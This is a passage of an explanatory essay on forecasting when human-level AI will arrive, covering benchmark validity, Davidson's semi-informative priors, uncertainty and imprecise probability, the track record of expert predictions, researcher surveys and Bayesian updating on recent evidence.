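A sceptic can accept all of these numbers and still question what they measure. A good test of intelligence picks out whatever makes people able to do intellectual work in general. The sceptic argues that without a theory of what that is, no one can tell whether a rising score means that human-level AI is nearer or only that developers have got better at the test. Deep Blue showed that progress in chess had meant only that developers had got better at the game.

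Thermometers suggest one possible answer. Instrument makers built good ones in the early 1700s, long before physicists knew what temperature was, and people could trust them because different thermometers in the same bath rose and fell together. Scores on AI tests also rise and fall together to some extent, which is why Epoch AI can summarise dozens of them in one number. But they can also differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC series, and 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Ordinary people can do both, so ARC-AGI-3 is not simply harder for everyone. The two tests were evidently measuring different things in machines, and nobody could have said beforehand which of them was closer to intelligence.

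The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was about a similar question. Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, and OpenAI announced that it "saturates" the test. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. ARC Prize uses one harness for every company's models and treats its result, 62.7%, as the fair comparison. The harness that produced 99.9% let Astra use tools OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a game. The Next Web headlined its report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

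It is unclear which score should be used to compare Astra with people. A person who uses a notebook while playing an unfamiliar game is still the one playing it. But working out what to remember is arguably a large part of the test, and if OpenAI's engineers did some of that work, they should get the credit for it. Choosing between the scores requires knowing whether managing memory is part of intelligence or an aid to it, which is the kind of thing a theory of intelligence would specify.

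ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported on 7 September, in *AGI has arrived*, that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, disputed that Astra was AGI. Such disputes arise partly because people mean different things by the term. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel on which seven of ten members expected AGI by 2030, while eight of ten thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. She could not see how AI that did everything the best experts can do would have that effect.

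### Judging the work

The best reply to the sceptic is to judge a machine by the work it does rather than ask whether it is intelligent. Cornish mine owners did not need a theory of heat to see how much water an engine had pumped out of the mine. In January Cotra listed things she thought AI probably would and would not be able to do by the end of 2026. She expected it to manage a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and budget, but not a wedding for 100. Guests could judge the results without a theory of intelligence. Her test for whether AI has automated AI research is just as practical. AI passes if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter.

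Cotra also expected that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to decide how many of the papers matter, but they won't need a theory of intelligence to do it. If some of the papers belong in a top journal, Cotra's forecast was too cautious.

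Judging machines by the work they do answers the objection when the task is to recognise human-level AI. If machines did all the intellectual work that people do, it would make little practical difference whether they had passed the right tests. Forecasting is harder because it concerns work that machines cannot do yet. A machine that proves theorems may be close to running a wedding or nowhere near it, and the theorems don't show which. Anyone who had judged Gemini by its 98% on the first ARC test would have wrongly expected it to do well on the third.

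## Whether a forecast made without a theory can be justified

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what probabilities someone could reasonably assign to the arrival of human-level AI if they knew little beyond how long people had tried and failed to build it. This is roughly the position of a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and has since received only a yearly letter saying that nobody has built human-level AI yet. That person has no theory of the mind, test scores or brain scans. The answer shows which part of a forecast can be justified with so little information and which part needs other evidence.

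### Seventy years of failure

Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance of another sunrise, knowing only that the sun has risen every day so far. Laplace started by treating every possible daily chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, then adjusted for the number of sunrises observed. After 100 sunrises, the rule gives a 101/102 chance of another. Applied to AI, with 64 years of failure by 2020, it gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

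But the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Nobody should start an ambitious research project with those odds. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first year's chance, 1/N. In the simplest version of his method, if *n* years have failed, then:

chance of success in the next k years = k ÷ (N − 1 + n + k)

N also has a more intuitive meaning, because the rule gives even odds of success within the first N − 1 years. Someone who chose an N of 300 in 1956 thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2255. After 70 failed years, the rule gives these results:

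| N | Next ten years | Next hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 58% |
| 50 | 7.8% | 46% |
| 100 | 5.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 2.6% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 9% |

Failed rolls of the 20-sided die taught the roller nothing about the odds, because the roller already knew how many sides it had. Nobody knows the yearly chance of achieving human-level AI, so each year without success is some evidence that the chance is low. This evidence changes a forecast less if the forecaster already thought the chance was low. Seventy years of failure would lower an initial estimate of 1/100 per year to 1/170, but would lower an initial estimate of 1/300 only to 1/370.

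Yudkowsky and Friedman treated confident late dates as no better founded than confident early ones. The rule only partly supports them. The ten-year chance is at most 12.5% for any N, so the person in isolation can say with some confidence that human-level AI will not arrive in the next ten years. They cannot say this about the next hundred years unless they started with a very large N. To be 90% sure, they would need an N of at least 831, which means having thought in 1956 that human-level AI had only a 50% chance of arriving by 2786. Davidson likewise concludes that the failures so far are weak evidence for a very low probability. A forecaster who gives a very low probability must have believed from the beginning that developing human-level AI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

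### Choosing N, and deciding what counts as a try

Davidson chose N by comparing human-level AI with other things people have attempted or achieved. He listed 11 major advances by scientific and technical fields, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he cautiously allowed for failures and got an N of about 300. Famous unsolved conjectures in mathematics have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that he thought N should be above 130. He favoured a value between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his best guess, but he called all the arguments for it fairly weak and said a reasonable person could choose a value at least three times higher or lower.

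The answer also depends on when people started trying. They have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so the count of years could start in 5000 BC. With an N of 300, that lowers the chance of success between 2020 and 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of those years, and weighting each year by its technological progress raises the chance to 3.1%.

What counts as a try makes a bigger difference. Years are a crude measure because researchers may do far more in one year than in another. Davidson also counted percentage increases in total research done and in the computing used to develop the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so these measures put many more tries between 2020 and 2036 than counting years does. His central estimate for that period was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing.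 When he assumed a higher chance of success on the first try and started counting in 2000, the computing estimate rose to 28%.

He combined these methods using weights he set by intuition, including an initial 10% on human-level AI being impossible, and estimated about an 8% chance that it arrives by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

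A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of his method, called the method useless because there was no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could judge. This is a fair complaint about the story behind the formula, since nobody in 1956 made one attempt at human-level AI and failed. It matters less for the results, because a forecaster can instead ask how likely success seemed within the first century of research, and an answer of 25% gives an N of about 300. The 25% is still a judgement for which nobody has much evidence.

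### A number, a range or nothing

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A casino faces risk, but on Knight's view an investor who asks when human-level AI will arrive faces uncertainty. A figure such as 2.6% is then false precision, because it lacks the kind of basis a casino has for its odds.

Ordinary people seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn in 1961 that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think the chance of black is less than one in three, and the second suggests that they think it is more, so no single probability for black fits both.

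One response is to give a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. The chance of drawing black is between 0 and two-thirds, and a person who knows nothing else about the urn may decline to narrow that range. Davidson thought it would be hard to justify an N below 50 or above 3,000. Those limits put the chance of human-level AI in the next ten years between 0.3% and 8%.

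Giving a range is more honest than giving 2.6%, but its ends are also precise numbers, and Davidson had to judge where to put them. A forecaster cannot avoid that judgment by letting the range include everything. If N can be arbitrarily large, the bottom of the range is zero, and no later evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

The usual reply to Knight is that people who have to act cannot avoid using probabilities. Suppose the medical school could spend $1 million now on more flexible courses, which would save it $25 million if human-level AI came within ten years. Judged by the average result, the change is worth making if the chance of that is above 4%, which it is if N is 100 but not if N is 300. A school that does nothing because it considers the odds unknowable makes the same choice as one that puts the chance below 4%.

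The philosopher Adam Elga gave a sharper version of the reply in 2010. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other, and you know in advance that you will be offered both. In the first, you win $15 if human-level AI arrives by 2050 and lose $10 if it does not. In the second, you win $15 if it does not arrive by then and lose $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your probability is "anywhere from 10% to 80%", each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so your view does not require you to accept either, and you could turn down both and give up a certain $5.

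These arguments show that making a decision requires comparing the probability with a threshold, but not that it requires a figure accurate to the nearest per cent. The school's choice shows only whether it puts the probability above or below 4%, and a school that cares more about avoiding disaster than about average results might make the change at 1%. Either school still has to act, so it cannot decline to judge the probability at all. In Elga's case, a person with a range of probabilities can notice that the two bets together cannot lose, and take both for that reason. Davidson says that only the first digit of his results means anything.

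### Twenty years away

If experts could foresee human-level AI by judgement alone, their past predictions should show it. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year.

Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Still, more predictions fell between 16 and 25 years ahead than that spread would suggest, including 21 of the 62 attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 attributed to other people. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. It did not hold up, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected date of death.

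Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and had read "expert authority" as "expert". As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec, Brooks and others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

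Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups differ, but it is not clear that any of them knows more. People who think human-level AI is close have a good reason to work on it, and this alone would make the researchers in the first row optimistic. Public statements are skewed in a similar way. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection with 65 predictions, finds that surveys of similar people give dates roughly a decade later than public statements do. All six of its predictions from before 1980 gave unusually early dates. Yet when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed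 computer scientists in the early 1970s, most of them correctly doubted that human-level AI would arrive by 2014, though far fewer people remember their forecasts.

Repeatedly predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away need not be foolish. Someone rolling a 20-sided die is always 14 rolls from an even chance of a 1. If human-level AI had the same chance of arriving each year, and an even chance of arriving within twenty years, there would still be a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of waiting sixty years without it. The long wait is evidence against the twenty-year predictions but does not refute them. Armstrong and Sotala found that the predictions already known to have failed clustered around the same number of years ahead as the rest. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failures were bound to be mostly predictions of a short wait.

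A more serious worry is that these experts never found out how accurate their forecasts were. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research which suggests that experts judge well when they repeat a task and quickly see their mistakes. A doctor who reads X-rays learns within days whether the patient had a fracture, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years has to wait that long to check the forecast, and is usually not asked for another. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

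### One event with two dates

Surveys at least reach people who do not volunteer their opinions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers 2,778 published AI researchers gave in October 2023. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and its combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. A smaller group estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and its combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

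It is hard to see how both forecasts could be right. Anyone defending both would have to name a job that people will still do better for 69 years after machines can do every task in 2047. Yudkowsky cited the same gap from the first round, held in 2016, and commenters on his essay suspected that the earlier questions about particular jobs had caused it. The gap has appeared in every round since, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains it.

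A much smaller change in wording also moved the date. Some researchers had to name the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and others had to give the chance for particular years, such as ten or twenty years ahead. Both kinds of answer describe the same probability curve, but in 2023 researchers given the first wording put even odds 17 years away, and those given the second put them 34 years away. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives figures of 29 and 46 years for the previous survey.

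The difference between the wordings was therefore 17 years in both surveys, and both answers fell by 12 years from one survey to the next. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy will still show that you have lost weight. Similarly, these surveys are poor evidence that human-level AI will come in 2047 rather than 2065, but fairly good evidence that ChatGPT and the other advances of that year made researchers expect it sooner.

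The dates have since moved again. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, the date was now 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded. People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

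In eight years, the date by which researchers expect AI to be able to do every task has moved from 2061 to 2042. A forecaster who is sure that next year's news will bring the date forward has a reason to bring it forward now, so anyone who expects the trend to continue ought to ask why the researchers have not already done so.

People who know more about AI have not always made more accurate forecasts either. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that members of the American public surveyed in 2018 gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2026, while the median expert in a separate study published in 2018 gave the same odds for 2061. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, the public's forecast will have been much closer, but few people would conclude that the public had better reasons for it.

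Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report of a survey by the publication Cybernews, gives the opinions of 103 researchers this October. Of these, 22% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% said that it needs a fundamental discovery. Only 34% gave neither of the first two answers, so at least 18% must have said that it needs such a discovery and also that it already exists or will within five years. Popper argued against putting a date on something that depends on a discovery nobody has yet made. The sample is small, though, and each researcher had to decide what counts as fundamental.

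### Forecasts that have come due

The deadlines for some AI forecasts have already passed, so forecasters can learn from them without waiting for human-level AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a probability of 8.6% that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records on other subjects, gave it 2.3%. In July 2025, AI systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard. On the squared scoring rule, where lower is better, the experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

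QOSHE's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) adds in its headline that the participants "were all wrong". One event cannot show that, since events with a probability of 8.6% sometimes happen. But both groups also underestimated AI's scores on several standard tests, and this repeated error in one direction counts against them.

Experts again underestimated AI this year. In April and May the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record then was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. More than four-fifths of the improvement that experts expected by December had appeared in under three weeks. The model already existed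 when the survey opened, so part of their error was about what AI could already do rather than how it would improve.

Other forecasters have erred the other way. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to outdo people at everything by the end of 2027. Early in 2026 its creators graded the part that covered 2025. They judged most of their descriptions on schedule, but found that measured progress was very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event 30 months into the story would take about 46 months. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, conceded its early prediction that AI agents would exist by mid-2025 but stumble a lot. His main complaint was that the scenario gave no probabilities for other ways things might go. Without those probabilities, readers can check whether the story is on schedule, but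 not whether its creators' confidence was justified.

Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by early January 2026. The question was still open in July, so that forecast scores 0.06, which is good. By 26 July, the forecasters had moved their median date for weakly general AI from September 2027 to August 2028, and their median for the stricter question from November 2030 to October 2032.

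The scored forecasts have missed in both directions, and they mostly concern particular tests a year or a few years ahead. Even over such short periods, surprises are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, and says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

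Forecasters would like to establish calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. This takes many more results than anyone has. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty independent events a 10% chance, and four happen instead of the expected two. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see four or more about 13% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that this one underestimates. For human-level AI there will be a single result. A good record of predicting test scores one year ahead is a reason to trust someone's predictions two years ahead, but a weak reason to trust their predictions about 2050.

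A poor record on short-term forecasts is better evidence about long-term forecasts than a good record is. If short-term progress has repeatedly surprised people in the same direction, they have reason to suspect that the dates in their long-term forecasts are off in that direction too.

Some of today's conflicting forecasts can eventually be scored for accuracy. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical puzzles, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30% or less, so one of these groups will score badly whether or not AI solves one by then.

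### The current forecasts compared

None of the longer-term forecasts in the table has been scored. Unless otherwise noted, each date is the one by which the forecasters gave even odds.

| Who, and when | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests that an ordinary graduate could pass | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system meets the stricter "general AI" conditions | October 2032 |
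| Cotra, early 2026 | AI beats the best experts at any task done remotely on a computer | Early 2030s |
| Researchers surveyed in December 2024, as given by Portfolio | Machines *could* do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that an affordable system on sale outdoes 90th-percentile professionals at desk work | 2047, if before 2100 |
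| Experts on the same panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The researchers surveyed in December 2024 | Machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Davidson, 2021 | Programs do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 20% chance by 2100 |

Differences in definition explain why the first row is earlier than the rest, but not the whole order. The researchers' date is for every task, including plumbing and surgery, while the Forecasting Research Institute's is for only 90% of desk work. The harder event should come later, yet its date is eight years earlier. The Institute asked different people, and it also requires a product to be on sale and a panel to agree about it, which could take some years after the machine is feasible. Still, anyone who accepts 2042 for every task would have to explain why an easier set of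 tasks would take until 2050.

The dates marked "if before 2100" are also earlier than the experts' overall forecast, because they apply only if agreed AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that only an 80% chance, so their overall forecast does not reach 50% until about 2057.

### How much the evidence has to add

Davidson's estimate differs from the others because he deliberately ignored what AI systems can do. He described this as a weakness of the method and meant others to adjust his figures using evidence of what the systems can do. So suppose the person in isolation comes out in October 2026 and reads about time horizons, test scores and mathematical papers written by machines.

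There is a standard way to make the adjustment. First turn the probability into odds. An N of 100 gave a 5.6% chance in the next ten years, which is odds of about 1 to 17. Then ask how much more likely this evidence would be if human-level AI were within ten years than if it were not, and multiply the odds by that factor:

| Factor | Chance in ten years, starting from N = 300 | Chance in ten years, starting from N = 100 |
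|---|---|---|
| 1 (the evidence is worthless) | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | 21% | 37% |
| 20 | 35% | 54% |
| 150 | 80% | 90% |

Much of the dispute is about the size of this factor. A sceptic who thinks the tests measure only skill at tests will put it near 1. Someone who thinks present methods need only more computing will put it far higher. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress by insight. People forecast grind fairly well. Video games, for example, come out late, but seldom extremely late. Insight is much harder to forecast, and mathematicians rarely predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. Armstrong and Sotala held that a forecaster may use the narrow margins suited to grind only after making a good case that no insight is missing.

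Nobody has yet shown whether human-level AI depends on a missing insight. Someone who can only place the factor between 2 and 20 gets a chance of between 5% and 54% that human-level AI will arrive by 2036. Even this wide range would lead the medical school to pay for its more flexible courses, since the bottom of the range is above 4%. The range is also incompatible with Calo's claim that such AI is at least a century away, and with any promise that it will be here by 2032.

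A narrower forecast needs a larger factor. Someone who starts from an N of 100 and wants to be 90% sure of human-level AI within ten years must claim that the evidence is about 150 times more likely if they are right than if they are wrong. To be 95% sure that it is more than a century away, they would need evidence that favours the long wait by a factor of about 11, or about 5 if they start from an N of 300, and recent test results give little support for a long wait. To defend a factor of 150, a forecaster would have to know how the abilities the tests measure relate to the ones machines still lack, which is a large part of what a functional understanding of intelligence would provide.
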